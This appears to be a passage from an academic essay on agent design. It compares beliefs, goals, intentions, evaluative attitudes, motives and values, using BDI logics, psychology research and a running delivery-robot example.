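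A third version of the agent schedules its tasks but can't reschedule them. It is due to buy ingredients at two and cook at six. At noon somebody tells it to clean the house, which takes three hours, so it misses the shopping and can't cook. Van Zee and colleagues conclude that an agent needs to be committed both to a goal and to acting at particular times.

Later work builds on *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective* (2009), in which Shoham treats intention as a database management problem. A planner does the practical reasoning and sends its results to the database, which has one part for beliefs and one for intentions, stored as timed actions. The database keeps the planned actions consistent with one another and with the agent's beliefs, but it doesn't determine which actions are worth doing.

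Checking each action separately isn't enough. When Bobby has the money for food or cleaning equipment but not both, its beliefs include:

$$\Diamond_0\,do(\text{food})_0 \;\land\; \Diamond_0\,do(\text{equip})_1 \;\land\; \neg\Diamond_0\,\big(do(\text{food})_0 \land do(\text{equip})_1\big)$$

Here $\Diamond_0$ means "it is possible at time 0 that", and the other subscripts give the times of the actions. To capture this, the logic has preconditions for sequences of actions as well as for single actions. An agent's beliefs and intentions are coherent if the agent can regard it as possible to carry out all its intended actions together. Van Zee, Dastani and colleagues argued that an earlier definition of coherence by Icard and colleagues was too weak, and proposed a stronger one.

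An agent in this theory stays committed to its planned actions as long as the database is coherent. When it learns something new, it first revises its beliefs according to the AGM postulates, a standard set of conditions on rational belief change named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. It then drops any intentions that no longer fit them. When it adopts a new intention, it may have to drop old ones, but it may not change its beliefs about the world to accommodate it. *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective* (2016) proves that this kind of revision amounts to using an ordering of the ways the world might be to determine the new beliefs, and a selection function to determine which intentions survive.

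Suppose the delivery robot's database contains the actions of climbing the stairs at 11:40 and handing over the parcel at 11:50. If the robot learns that there is no way up, it has to drop both actions because they are now impossible. But if the sender recalls the parcel, the actions remain possible, so the database is still coherent and the robot keeps them. The planner has to intervene, for instance by adding an intention to return the parcel at 11:50. The robot then drops the delivery because it can't be in both places at that time.

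This shows that the database provides only part of what Bratman meant by commitment. The theory assumes that the agent has already settled on the new intention, so an existing intention can't block it merely by being older. If the planner passed every request to the database, Bobby would again never finish its tasks. For existing intentions to constrain new ones, the planner would have to filter requests before they reached the database, much as Pollack's agents did.

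### When a commitment ends

Anyone who knew that the robot was open-minded could have said at 11:30 which changes would make it drop its intention to deliver the parcel. The rover can never complete its intention to keep its battery charged, but if it is single-minded, it will still drop that intention once the battery is beyond repair.

The robot's tendency to avoid disturbing people persists without any such condition. An engineer could remove it by changing the program, or it could weaken over the years, but neither would happen because the robot had achieved something or found it impossible. Suppose a fire drill fills the corridors, so that the robot can't get through without disturbing people. A single-minded agent that intended to disturb nobody would give up that intention and might then push through the crowd, but a robot that is averse to disturbing people will still look for the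 route that disturbs the fewest people.

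## Evaluative attitudes

The robot's reluctance to disturb people is the kind of state that psychologists call an "attitude". Albarracin, Zanna and colleagues write in *Attitudes*, the opening chapter of a handbook on the subject, that hundreds of definitions exist. They take the most conventional one from Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken (1993), who define an attitude as a psychological tendency that people express by "evaluating a particular entity with some degree of favor or disfavor".

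The entity can be almost anything, including a person, an event or oneself. Because the definition requires a tendency, one kind word about a neighbour doesn't count as an attitude. The definition also allows for degrees, so someone who slightly likes her neighbour and someone who adores him both have an attitude towards him. It doesn't mention anything the person who holds the attitude is trying to bring about.

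Albarracin and colleagues distinguish attitudes from beliefs, feelings and behaviour. For them, a belief concerns how likely an object is to have some attribute, for example that Coca-Cola is sweet. Feelings needn't be about anything in particular, and when they are, they can still conflict with the person's evaluation. For example, a dieter walking past a bakery may enjoy the smell but be wary of the cookies. Katz and Stotland proposed in 1959 that attitudes have cognitive, affective and behavioural components, but Albarracin and colleagues treat beliefs, feelings and behaviour as causes and effects of attitudes. This seems better, because a fear of dogs can't easily explain why someone dislikes dogs if the fear is already part of the dislike.

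The handbook also counts evaluations that people make on the spot as attitudes. Someone may remember that she likes strawberry ice cream, or work out whether she wants it only when a waiter asks, using whatever comes to mind. Many experiments measure only a temporary change on an attitude scale, and a definition that required a stable memory would exclude them. But we can predict little about what she will order next month from a judgement that she makes at the table and forgets by the next day. It is therefore clearer to call this judgement an evaluation and to keep "evaluative attitude" for the lasting tendency that it may or may not express.

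### Dormancy

Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz sort affective states partly by whether they have an object, how long they last, and whether they can lie dormant and become active again. An evaluative attitude has an object, lasts a long time and is usually dormant. By contrast, a gloomy mood can last all day without being about anything, and a fright at a loud noise is over in seconds.

Earlier psychologists called some of these lasting states sentiments. William McDougall pointed out in *An Introduction to Social Psychology* that a man can hate someone while feeling no emotion and not thinking of that person. Hating someone means being liable to feel various emotions when that person comes to mind, depending on the person's situation. In *Emotions Emotional Dispositions*, G. F. Stout gives the example of a cat that dislikes a child. The cat isn't angry all day, but it tends to become angry whenever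 it sees the child nearby.

In a passage that Stout quotes in *Sentiment and Emotion*, Alexander Shand described in 1896 how hatred shows itself as circumstances change. Someone who hates a thing wants to get away from it, unless he can damage it. He is hopeful or despondent depending on his chances, angry or afraid when he can't avoid it, and sorry when it prospers. These desires and emotions have little in common except their object and the fact that he is against it.

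Unlike a suspended goal, a dormant attitude involves no unfinished task. The rover Curiosity had a task to resume when it suspended its experiment to recharge. A man who hates his former business partner may not think about him for months, but he will still be annoyed to hear that the partner has won a prize.

### Profiles of dispositions

Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, gives one account of everything called an attitude, from believing and intending to loving baseball. To have an attitude is mainly to have dispositions that are close enough to its stereotype, the pattern of dispositions people ordinarily associate with it. For example, someone who values her marriage is disposed to say so. She also gives time to its problems without resentment, doesn't seriously consider an affair, is willing to compromise her career, and feels alarmed if her husband's feelings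 seem to change.

A person can partly match a stereotype. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, Alfred owes his career in part to Bertie, an older manager who later had to retire after some embarrassing indiscretions. Alfred sincerely says that he is grateful. He would react gratefully if Bertie appeared looking rumpled and insecure, but not if Bertie looked sleek and confident. Schwitzgebel says that Alfred is "kind of" grateful. He thinks that once we have described how Alfred would act, think and feel, there is nothing more to report.

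Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, argue that there is more to find out. In their view, someone who believes something has a mental representation of it, stored as literally as data in a computer. A person who behaves inconsistently may have two contradictory beliefs in separate stores, and may use one when she speaks and plans and the other in quick reactions, such as crossing the street to avoid someone. They also argue that storage can be tested. If someone has stored the belief that there are eight planets but has to infer that there are fewer than 127, she should take longer to confirm the second statement.

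Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's paper is mostly about belief, though they expect a theory of belief to fit with theories of other attitudes. It is less clear what an agent would have to store to be against something. The delivery robot's planner might simply add a penalty to each route for every person the robot expects to interrupt, without storing any sentence meaning that disturbing people is bad. This robot still seems to be against disturbing people. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could accept this if they counted the penalty as a representation.

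Edouard Machery compared attitudes to character traits in 2016. A person's courage depends on several mental states and abilities, including her moral beliefs, fear reactions, pride and self-control, but it isn't identical to any of them. Similarly, Machery holds that an attitude is a broad disposition to think, feel and act towards an object in ways that reflect some preference. An attitude can depend on beliefs, emotions, associations and self-control, and has an overall strength and direction, either for the object or against it.

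Bunge (2017), in *The Nature of Attitudes*, agrees that attitudes are traits but objects to describing them by an overall strength and direction. His example is Jack, who is kind to women in equal or subordinate positions and hostile to women in superior ones. If his kindness and hostility balance, Machery's account implies that Jack has no attitude towards women, just like a man who is indifferent to them. Bunge therefore describes an attitude as a profile of how someone would act, think and feel in different kinds of situation. He discusses attitudes towards social groups but says many of his conclusions may apply to other objects.

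Bunge takes this idea from research on personality. In 1994, Shoda, Mischel and Wright published a study of children at a summer camp. Over six weeks, observers recorded how the children behaved in five kinds of situation: when another child teased them or approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them. A child might be very verbally aggressive when teased, less so when warned or punished, and barely so when praised. The researchers found that children had stable patterns, which differed between children. An average over all five situations would have hidden these patterns.

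An overall score can still be useful, for example to an office manager who is choosing between two robots and only wants to know which one disturbs people less. But to predict what a robot will do outside a particular meeting room, she needs to know how it responds to meetings.

### Tests for telling them apart

| Test | Belief | Goal | Intention | Evaluative attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is it about? | a proposition | usually a proposition | an action or outcome | an object, person, activity or idea |
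| Can the agent achieve it? | no, though it can be true | yes, or keep it satisfied | yes | no |
| What ends it? | evidence against it, if the agent responds properly | success, impossibility or a change of goals | whatever the agent's commitment strategy allows | no particular event, though it may fade or change with experience |
| Does it come in degrees? | yes, as confidence | the goal is met or unmet, though some goals have priority over others | the matter is settled or not, though agents differ in how readily they reconsider | yes, as strength of favour or disfavour |
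| Does it tolerate conflict? | contradictory beliefs are a fault | the agent should be able to achieve its goals together | the agent should be able to carry out its intentions together | yes, an agent can favour things that compete |
| What does it lead the agent to do? | nothing without something the agent wants | whatever would achieve this goal | one course of action, with details to fill in | indefinitely many things, some with opposite aims |

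The first test is the least reliable because it depends on wording. "Leah wants a plum" seems to be about an object, but she wants to have the plum, which is something she can achieve. Asking whether anything would count as finishing is more helpful. This test also has exceptions, so it is best to use several together.

Loving one's family passes all the tests for an evaluative attitude. A father is never finished loving his daughter, and his love may lead him to drive her to hospital one year and to stay out of her way the next. Schwitzgebel suggests that love may also require actually manifesting some of the relevant dispositions. If so, love can be dormant for a short time, but perhaps not for a whole lifetime. A father who would do anything for his daughter in an emergency but never does anything for her in ordinary life may not count as loving her.

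The rover's goal of keeping its battery at 10 per cent or more is harder to classify because it is unending. It is still a goal, because it is met equally well at 11 per cent and at 90 per cent. A rover that valued having charge would prefer 90 per cent, and might give up a minor experiment to get it.

A lifelong ambition is a goal, though it can also look like an evaluative attitude. Suppose a woman has wanted since childhood to sail round the world. The ambition has affected where she lives and how she spends her money, and she often goes for months without thinking about it. She achieves it once she has sailed round the world, but her love of sailing may continue afterwards.

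Like an evaluative attitude, a habit has no finishing point, and it can persist unnoticed for years. A man might turn left out of the station every morning even though his new office is to the right. He needn't like turning left, and he won't miss it if roadworks force him to stop. If all the meetings move to the long corridor, a robot that takes it from habit will keep doing so, but one that takes it because it is against disturbing people will change its route.

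### A belief that the object is good

Some philosophers and psychologists would prefer fewer kinds of mental state. Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge that an attitude could be defined as a belief. Someone's favourable attitude towards social psychology might then be the probability she assigns to social psychology being good.

The best argument for this reduction is that it is often hard to find any difference between the belief and the attitude. Schwitzgebel describes a neighbour he calls Ethan, who had an expensive new pickup truck but said he couldn't afford a four-year university. If Ethan consistently lived this way, we could say that he believed the truck was more important than the education, that he valued it more, or that he wanted it more. The three descriptions emphasise slightly different things, but they involve nearly the same dispositions.

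Eagly and Chaiken replied that people can check at least some beliefs against evidence. People from very different groups agree that water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius, but not about politics or art. This is a weak objection to the reduction. Albarracin and colleagues note that people agree closely about who is physically attractive, and many beliefs about the distant past cannot be checked.

David Lewis published a mathematical objection in 1988 to a related view, on which wanting something to happen is just believing that it would be good. Suppose Nadia wonders whether her sister will visit at New Year. Let $A$ be the proposition that her sister visits, and $G$ the proposition that a visit would be good. $C(G)$ is Nadia's confidence in $G$, from 0 to 1, and $V(A)$ is how much she wants $A$. To keep the example simple, suppose a visit is worth 1 if $G$ is true and 0 if it is false. In one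 standard version of decision theory, $V(A)$ is the average value of the ways $A$ might come true, weighted by their probability given $A$:

$$V(A) = C(G \mid A)$$

The view that Lewis was criticising says instead that $V(A) = C(G)$. The two agree at first if Nadia considers all four combinations equally likely. But suppose a reliable friend then tells her that at least one of $A$ and $G$ is true:

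| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Her sister visits, and a visit would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Her sister visits, and a visit would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Her sister doesn't visit, and a visit would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Her sister doesn't visit, and a visit would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Nadia's confidence that a visit would be good rises from 1/2 to 2/3. But her sister visits in two of the remaining cases, which are equally likely, and the visit would be good in only one of them. So $V(A)$ is still 1/2, and Nadia wants a visit no more than before.

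The same problem arises with other numbers. Learning $A$ can't change $V(A)$, because $V(A)$ already depends only on the ways $A$ might come true. If $V(A)$ always equalled $C(G)$, learning $A$ could never change Nadia's confidence in $G$ either. But after her friend's message, learning $A$ would lower that confidence from 2/3 to 1/2. The argument assumes that new information changes how likely the possibilities are without changing how good each one is.

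A defender of the belief view could say that wanting a visit is believing that it would be good *on the supposition that it happens*. Nadia's confidence in this is 1/2 both before and after the message, so it matches her desire. Lewis's argument therefore seems to rule out the simplest version of the view but not this more careful one. The argument also concerns desires for propositions, and someone could reject the belief view of those desires while still holding that liking a person is believing him to be good.

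A different problem arises if a robot has the sentence "disturbing people is bad" in a database that its planner never reads. In a similar case from Schwitzgebel, a brain scanner finds the sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall" in Andi's memory, but she guesses that they are three feet tall at birth and is surprised when a zookeeper corrects her. Schwitzgebel concludes that she doesn't believe the sentence. Someone who thinks evaluative attitudes are beliefs could also deny that the robot believes its stored sentence. But even if we connect the database to the planner, the robot won't avoid disturbing people unless the planner is built to avoid whatever is labelled bad in the database. The robot's disfavour therefore depends on how the planner is built as well as on the sentence.

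### A bundle of conditional goals

If a designer gave the robot enough separate goals about people in different situations, it might seem not to need evaluative attitudes. Bunge's profiles appear to support reducing evaluative attitudes to goals in this way, since they describe what someone would do in different situations.

However, Bunge's profiles also include thoughts and feelings. He argues that disgust and anger towards a group lead to different behaviour, because people tend to avoid those who disgust them but may confront those who anger them. People can also have feelings without a relevant goal. A woman may grieve for her dead brother because she loved him, although she knows she can do nothing for him now. This is a good objection to the reduction for people, but it doesn't apply to a robot that has no feelings.

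A list of goals also doesn't explain why the goals belong together. Mischel and Shoda, whose model Bunge uses, explain a person's profile with a fairly stable network of beliefs, feelings, goals and other states. Each situation activates part of the network, and different parts lead to different behaviour. Someone very sensitive to rejection, for example, may be unusually tender while his partner's attention is on him and aggressive when it is on other people. Both come from his anxious expectation that his partner will reject him.

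The same question arises for two delivery robots, one with forty separate rules about people and the other with a single penalty for disturbing them. The two might behave identically in every situation their designers tested. If both then learn that people wearing headphones don't notice robots, the second lowers its estimate of how much it disturbs these people and stops making detours around them anywhere in the building. The first keeps making detours until somebody changes the relevant rules.

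The designer could add rules about how to respond to new information, and perhaps the two robots would eventually behave alike under all conditions. Schwitzgebel would then probably say that both have the attitude. He imagines aliens who happily trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, plan how to get more molybdenum, and feel pleasure when they succeed. In his view, they value molybdenum over gold whatever is inside them, even if they are made entirely of balsa wood. If he is right, a complete enough set of conditional goals could amount to an evaluative attitude, at least in an agent without feelings. But no designer could write down every rule in advance, and she would have to know what the robot was against to choose the next rule.

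### A preference ordering

A preference ordering ranks possible outcomes from best to worst. It does better than a list of goals on several of the tests. It has no finishing point and can guide any number of choices. If we also give each outcome a number, as with the payoffs in Rao and Georgeff's decision trees, the ordering can represent how much delay the robot would accept to avoid interrupting an interview. The aliens' trades of gold for molybdenum are evidence of such an ordering.

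We can't tell from a preference ordering alone whether the agent favours anything. Two voters may both prefer the first candidate to the second, even if one likes both and the other dislikes both. We could fix this by adding a neutral point to the ordering. The voter who likes both candidates would rank them above it, and the other voter would rank both below it.

Separating one attitude from everything else that affects the ordering is harder. The robot might rank the long corridor above the short one because it is against disturbing people, or because crowds slow it down. We could tell which by adding more outcomes to the ordering, such as a route past people who are asleep and out of the way. A robot concerned only with speed would take this route, while one that wanted to disturb nobody might avoid it. But the attitude is then the contribution that disturbance makes to the ordering, which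 also depends on the robot's deadlines, its battery and anything else it cares about.

A preference ordering leaves out some conflicts between an agent's attitudes. Suppose a dieter outside a bakery is both drawn to the cookies and wary of them. If she walks on, her ordering ranks walking on above going in. Someone who has never cared for cookies would have the same ranking, so it doesn't represent the conflict that made the dieter's choice difficult. Evaluative attitudes help to determine an agent's preferences, but we can't infer from the preferences alone which attitudes produced them.

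### Evaluations, intentions and behaviour in people

People's responses can conflict with values they sincerely hold. Bunge imagines a white doctor, Sarah, who condemns racism, goes to anti-racist rallies and encourages young black people to study medicine. But she stands further away from her black patients and makes less eye contact with them than she does with her white patients. She is sorry when she learns this, but finds it hard to change.

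Bunge based Sarah on experimental findings. In studies by Dovidio and colleagues and by Dotsch and Wigboldus, even people with egalitarian values often kept more distance from black people or made less eye contact with them. In a computer simulation used by Correll and colleagues, participants had to decide quickly whether someone was holding a gun, and they tended to mistake ambiguous objects for guns when a black person was holding them.

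Psychologists often study such responses with the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which people sort items into categories as fast as possible. Someone might respond faster when black people share a category with negative words than when white people do. Scores depend partly on the situation. Richeson and Ambady (2001) found that men who expected to meet a woman in a superior role showed a bias against women on an IAT, while men who expected to meet a woman of equal or lower status showed a bias in their favour. Dasgupta and colleagues (2009) found that making people feel disgust increased their bias against gay people and making them angry increased their bias against Arabs.

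Indirect tests of this kind often correlate only weakly with one another. Bunge also cites two meta-analyses, from 2009 and 2013, that found the tests to be relatively poor predictors of how people respond to others. Machery concluded that different tests measure different parts of the complex state that makes up an attitude, rather than that people have no lasting attitudes and merely react to their circumstances. Bunge replies that other theories can explain the weak correlations equally well, as long as they allow that the tests measure different mental states.

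The summer camp study is better evidence that something lasting is involved, since each child's behaviour varied between situations in a stable pattern. It also suggests why a general score predicts individual actions poorly. We can't use a child's average level of aggression to predict how she will respond to praise, and may not be able to use a man's average attitude towards women to predict how he will treat his new manager.

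An intention concerns a particular action, so it can differ from an agent's evaluative attitude without the agent being irrational. Ann may dislike going to the dentist but still intend to go on Monday, and then go. But if Sarah intends to treat all her patients alike, she may fail without noticing or changing her mind. Under Rao and Georgeff's axiom AI3, an agent who intends a simple action next will attempt it. Treating every patient alike isn't a simple action, because it depends on hundreds of small movements that Sarah never decides to make.

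## Motives and values as sources of goals

The word "motive" can refer to someone's reason for a particular action or to a state that gives her goals in the first place. Suppose Leah drives her neighbour to the airport. If she does it because he looked after her cat, her motive is what Anscombe called *backward-looking*, since her reason is something that has already happened. If she does it so that he will lend her his ladder, her motive is *forward-looking*, and Anscombe held that a forward-looking motive is an intention. If we say she does it out of friendship, we interpret her action without referring to a past event or a further aim.

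All of these explain something Leah did. Agent designers need a word for a state that can exist before the agent has done anything and that explains why it adopts certain goals or ranks them in a certain way. From here on, "motive" means such a state. A greedy man who never gets a chance to enrich himself has a motive, although greed was never his reason for any action.

### Motive generators and comparators

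So far, people have given the delivery robot its goals by putting a parcel in its tray and entering an address. Suppose that on its way back to the lobby it passes a man who has collapsed. It may correctly believe that he is on the floor, and it may have a stored plan for calling the front desk, but it has no goal that the plan would serve, so it drives round him. A designer could add a rule that creates the goal of getting help whenever the robot sees someone on the floor, but this rule isn't a belief, a goal or an intention.

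Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, call such things motivators, a broad category covering whatever tends to produce, modify or select between actions in the light of the agent's beliefs. A *motive generator*, such as the rule about collapsed people, produces new motives, including goals. A *motive comparator*, such as a rule that getting help comes before delivering parcels, resolves conflicts between motives. In Beaudoin and Sloman's view, people have many independent motivators, so we can't explain their actions by deriving all their goals from a single top-level one.

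A goal has derivative importance if it matters only as a means to something else. Suppose Leah wants to catch the five o'clock train because she wants to have dinner with her sister. If the six o'clock would also get her there in time, catching the earlier train may be unimportant, however much the dinner matters. The dinner may have non-derivative importance, because she cares about her sister and not about some further result. Sloman observed that people sometimes come to value a subgoal as an end because they have forgotten the reason for it. For example, a man who started saving to buy a house might keep saving for decades after buying one.

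To study these processes, Beaudoin and Sloman designed a simulated nursery in which a robot nursemaid looks after robot babies. The babies can fall into ditches, run out of charge or injure one another, and the nursemaid sends simpler robots to fetch them.

The nursemaid can't think about every danger at once. On Sloman's account, each new goal has a degree of *insistence*, a quick and rough measure of how important and urgent it is. A filter blocks goals that fall below a threshold, which rises when the agent is busy with something important. Because the measure is rough, the filter may let a trivial goal through and block a serious one. Once a goal gets through, the agent can assess it properly. It may be urgent because it will soon be too late to pursue it, like catching a train, or because every delay makes the result somewhat worse, like handing in an essay that loses five marks a day.

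Sloman later contrasted motivation that comes from an agent's architecture with motivation by reward. On a reward-based theory, an agent adopts a goal because it expects achieving it to bring something good, such as pleasure. But a motive generator can produce a goal without the agent predicting any benefit to itself. The robot that calls the front desk, for example, needn't expect a reward for doing so. The benefit may instead explain why evolution or a designer gave the agent that generator.

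A motive generator also needn't be an evaluative attitude. A timer that gives the robot the goal of recharging at midnight is a motive generator, but it doesn't make the robot favour anything. The robot's reluctance to disturb people can act as a generator when it gives the robot the goal of moving out of a doorway, and as a comparator when it leads the robot to choose one route over another.

### Agents with motivations

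*Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1998) uses motivations to define autonomy. It counts any object with a goal as an agent, even if we ascribe the goal only because the object is useful to us. A table that holds up someone's computer is therefore her agent for supporting the computer. An autonomous agent must also have motivations from which it generates its own goals. The paper's example of a motivation is greed, which doesn't specify a state of affairs to bring about but may give someone the goal of robbing a bank if his other motivations permit.

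One model represents a motivation as a triple $\langle m, v, b \rangle$, in which $m$ is the kind of motivation, $v$ is its strength and $b$ records whether the strength is fixed. The agent has a store of possible goals. It works out how much each set of these goals would contribute to its motivations, given the goals it already has, and adopts the set that would contribute most. It can also drop goals when doing so would contribute more to its motivations. For example, if a robot's "hunger" grows as its battery runs down, at some point recharging will contribute more than exploring a basement, and the robot will adopt the goal of recharging.

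Motivations in this theory include at least two kinds. Greed resembles an evaluative attitude because it persists after a greedy man has robbed a bank. Hunger is more like a passing need, since eating reduces it. The third member of the triple partly captures this difference, because the strength of greed could be fixed while that of hunger varies.

The word "autonomous" also suggests more independence than these agents have. Somebody has to fill the store of goals, and Luck and d'Inverno treat an agent's range of motivations as fixed and innate. A designer who supplies both determines what the robot can pursue, but not when it will pursue each goal. The robot also doesn't need a request to keep acting.

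An agent that generates its own goals may generate more than it can plan for. *Motivation-based direction of planning attention in agents with goal autonomy* (Norman, 1997) addresses this problem with *alarms*. Each waiting goal has an alarm whose intensity changes over time, and the goal gets the planner's attention when the intensity passes a threshold. In Norman's simulated warehouse, one of the agent's motives is to keep the warehouse fully stocked, and this produces particular restocking goals. Some goals respond to unexpected events and others recur at certain times of day, so the agent may generate a goal long before it should act on it. Opportunities, dangers and the agent's other commitments can affect an alarm, and the agent adjusts the threshold to control how many goals reach the planner.

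An alarm therefore doesn't measure how much the agent values something. Suppose the robot has to recharge within ten minutes and deliver a parcel by next Friday. The alarm for recharging should be much more intense now, even if the delivery matters more.

### Evaluations hidden in BDI programs

Ordinary BDI systems also rank options, though it is often hard to find where they do so. In Rao and Georgeff's 1995 model, the ranking starts as payoffs in a decision tree, which they convert into possible worlds. Suppose an aircraft may meet either a strong or a weak headwind. The procedure copies the tree for each wind and removes the chance event from both copies. It repeats this for any other chance events until only choices remain, and each resulting tree is a possible world. The probabilities of these worlds become part of the belief relation, and the payoffs of the paths through them become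 part of the desire relation. A rule such as maximising expected utility then selects the best paths, which make up the intention worlds.

The air-traffic system OASIS shows that a model's payoffs can be left out of the program that implements it. In the model, an aircraft's agent desires every path on which the aircraft arrives at the right time, and it intends the best of these on criteria such as fuel consumption and aircraft performance. In the program, the agents' plans include only the most fuel-efficient trajectories, and the agents don't compare the fuel that different paths use. An aircraft might also arrive on time by flying low at full speed, but its agent has no plan for doing that.

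The preference for saving fuel therefore affects every flight, although nobody could find it by inspecting the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. It lies in the engineers' choice of plans. If fuel became much less important, the engineers would have to write new plans because they couldn't just give it less weight.

Preferences can also be implicit in programs written in AgentSpeak, a language Rao introduced in 1996. An AgentSpeak program can have several plans for the same event, each with a context condition that must be true before the agent can use the plan. Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues point out in *No Pizza for You* (2017) that programmers may set priorities just by ordering the plans in a file. If the plan for the long corridor comes before the plan for the short one, the robot will take the long corridor whenever it can, with no reason given in the program.

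The programmer could instead add a context condition to the short-corridor plan, so that the robot can use it only when no meeting is in progress. This condition has the same form as one requiring the fire door to be open, even though a closed fire door makes the route impossible and a meeting only makes it undesirable. If builders then block the long corridor during a meeting, the robot will conclude that it can't reach the office, although it could go quietly past the meeting room.

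### Priorities between kinds of attitude

The BOID (beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires) architecture makes some of these rankings explicit. It represents each of these attitudes with rules. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) explain in *BOID* that a rule lets the agent move from $a$ to $b$ if $b$ is consistent with what the agent has already concluded. Every rule has a priority, and the priorities determine the agent's type. A selfish agent applies its desire rules before its obligation rules, and a social agent does the reverse.

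For example, suppose the delivery robot has promised Maya her parcel and its battery is half empty. It has an obligation rule that if it has promised a delivery, it makes the delivery, and a desire rule that if its battery is half empty, it stays on the charger. A social robot applies the obligation rule first and concludes that it will deliver the parcel. It then can't apply the desire rule, because staying on the charger is inconsistent with making the delivery. A selfish robot applies the desire rule first and stays on the charger.

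Priorities between kinds of attitude don't help when two obligations conflict. In an example that Pandžić and colleagues adapt from John Horty, someone has promised to meet a friend for lunch and comes across a drowning child on the way. A programmer can give the obligation to help the child a higher priority, but the program contains only the right answer, without the reasoning behind it. They therefore add rules that link purposes to actions. Under these rules, the agent ought to help the child in order to save a life and ought to meet the friend in order to avoid breaking promises.

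These two kinds of rule resemble Anscombe's backward-looking and forward-looking motives. "The child is drowning, so help" starts from a fact, whereas "in order to save a life, help" starts from a purpose. An agent that reasons from purposes still needs to rank them, since it must put saving a life above keeping a promise. But it can reuse that ranking in other situations, such as when it has promised to return a book and comes across a house on fire.

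### Goals from ranked outcomes

Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015), in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, object that BDI models fix an agent's desires and intentions in advance and check only afterwards whether they are consistent. They instead derive desires, goals and intentions from a single ranking of acceptable outcomes. In their main example, Alice is deciding what to do on Saturday afternoon. She would most like to visit John. If she can't, she would like to visit her parents, and failing that she will watch a film at home. They write this as a rule:

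$$\text{Saturday} \Rightarrow \text{visit John} \odot \text{visit parents} \odot \text{watch a film}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means "or, if that isn't possible, then". All three outcomes are acceptable to Alice, so all three are desires. Her goal is the one she prefers. Her intention is the best outcome that doesn't conflict with her beliefs, and her *social* intention is the best one that also breaks no rules. Governatori and colleagues consider what happens if John is away, and if he is confined to his home for a minor crime and the law forbids visitors:

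| | John is free and at home | John is away | John may not have visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | visit John | visit John | visit John |
| Intention | visit John | visit parents | visit John |
| Social intention | visit John | visit parents | visit parents |

For Governatori and colleagues, an agent can have a goal that it believes it can't achieve. Alice, for example, still has the goal of visiting John when she knows that he is away. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent must believe that it can achieve its goals, so a goal in their sense is closer to what Governatori and colleagues call an intention.

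The method explains how Alice's intention can change while her ranking stays the same. However, it takes the ranking as given, and the ranking covers only free Saturdays. We would need another ranking for an evening when John and her parents both invite her to dinner, and we couldn't derive it from the first. If we knew that Alice valued John's company more than her parents', we could at least guess it.

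### Choosing plans by values

Cranefield and colleagues rank plans by values because values apply to many kinds of decision. In one of their examples, a man who is trying to lose weight has cake on his birthday. He gives up a little health to enjoy the day, but he can still walk to the shop to buy the cake instead of driving. The value he places on health affects how he travels as well as what he eats. They also draw on Shalom Schwartz's psychological research, according to which people share a set of basic values but rank them differently, and their values stay fairly stable throughout their lives.

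Their example is a care robot that has to choose a meal for an elderly person. The options are toast, a frozen meal, and pizza from either a local company or a cheaper, less sustainable multinational. The relevant values are the person's desires, health, wealth and sustainability. Each value $v$ has a fixed target $T(v)$ and a current level of satisfaction $S(v)$, which falls over time if nothing promotes the value. Each plan has numbers for how much it would raise or lower these levels. The robot picks the plan that makes the following sum as small as possible, where $S(v)$ is the level after the plan and $\mathrm{sal}(v,g)$ is how relevant the value is to the goal $g$:

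$$\sum_{v} \mathrm{sal}(v,g)\,\big(\max\{T(v)-S(v),\,0\}\big)^2$$

Squaring the shortfall makes large shortfalls count for much more than small ones. If someone has eaten badly all week, health will strongly influence their next meal. After several healthy meals, it will influence the next one less, although the person doesn't value health any less.

Cranefield and colleagues report that the program chooses toast if wealth overrides everything else. It chooses the multinational's pizza if wealth matters somewhat more than the person's desires and health, and sustainability doesn't matter at all. In another case, the four values are equally relevant, each has a target of 100, and the current levels are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. They report that local pizza is best here, but this doesn't seem to follow from their formula. The frozen meal does better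 than local pizza on health, wealth and sustainability. The pizza does better only on desire, which is already above its target and so adds nothing to the sum. The frozen meal's total is 6,554, lower than the pizza's total of about 9,521, so the robot should choose the frozen meal.

The formula also implies that a value has no influence once its level is far enough above its target. This is reasonable for a craving, but not for a moral value. A robot that had disturbed nobody all morning could build up such a surplus that the value would not count against interrupting a job interview. The framework allows a designer to use a different function of the shortfall, which would probably be better for values like this one.

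### The same weights with a new goal

A simpler calculation shows how values differ from goals. Suppose the delivery robot gives each plan a cost and chooses the plan with the lowest. Each person it interrupts costs 3 points, each minute it takes costs 1 point, and each minute that an injured person has to wait for help costs 10 points. If $d$ is the number of people it interrupts, $m$ is the number of minutes it takes and $h$ is the number of minutes that an injured person waits, then:

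$$\text{cost} = 3d + m + 10h$$

The short corridor takes four minutes and leads past three people who are talking. The long corridor takes nine minutes and is empty. At first the robot's goal is to deliver a parcel, and nobody is injured. Later, someone in the same office cuts his hand, and the robot gets the goal of bringing him a first-aid kit:

| Goal | Short corridor | Long corridor | Choice |
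|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel | $3(3) + 4 + 10(0) = 13$ | $3(0) + 9 + 10(0) = 9$ | long |
| Bring the first-aid kit | $3(3) + 4 + 10(4) = 53$ | $3(0) + 9 + 10(9) = 99$ | short |

The robot reverses its ranking of the two routes without changing any of its weights. Disturbing people still counts against a route as much as before, so the robot would take an empty route if one also took four minutes. Somebody who watched it go past the three people might miss this and think that it no longer gave disturbing them any weight. The weight for injured people was also present during the parcel delivery, but it made no difference because nobody was hurt.

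### Whether the weights are only a utility function

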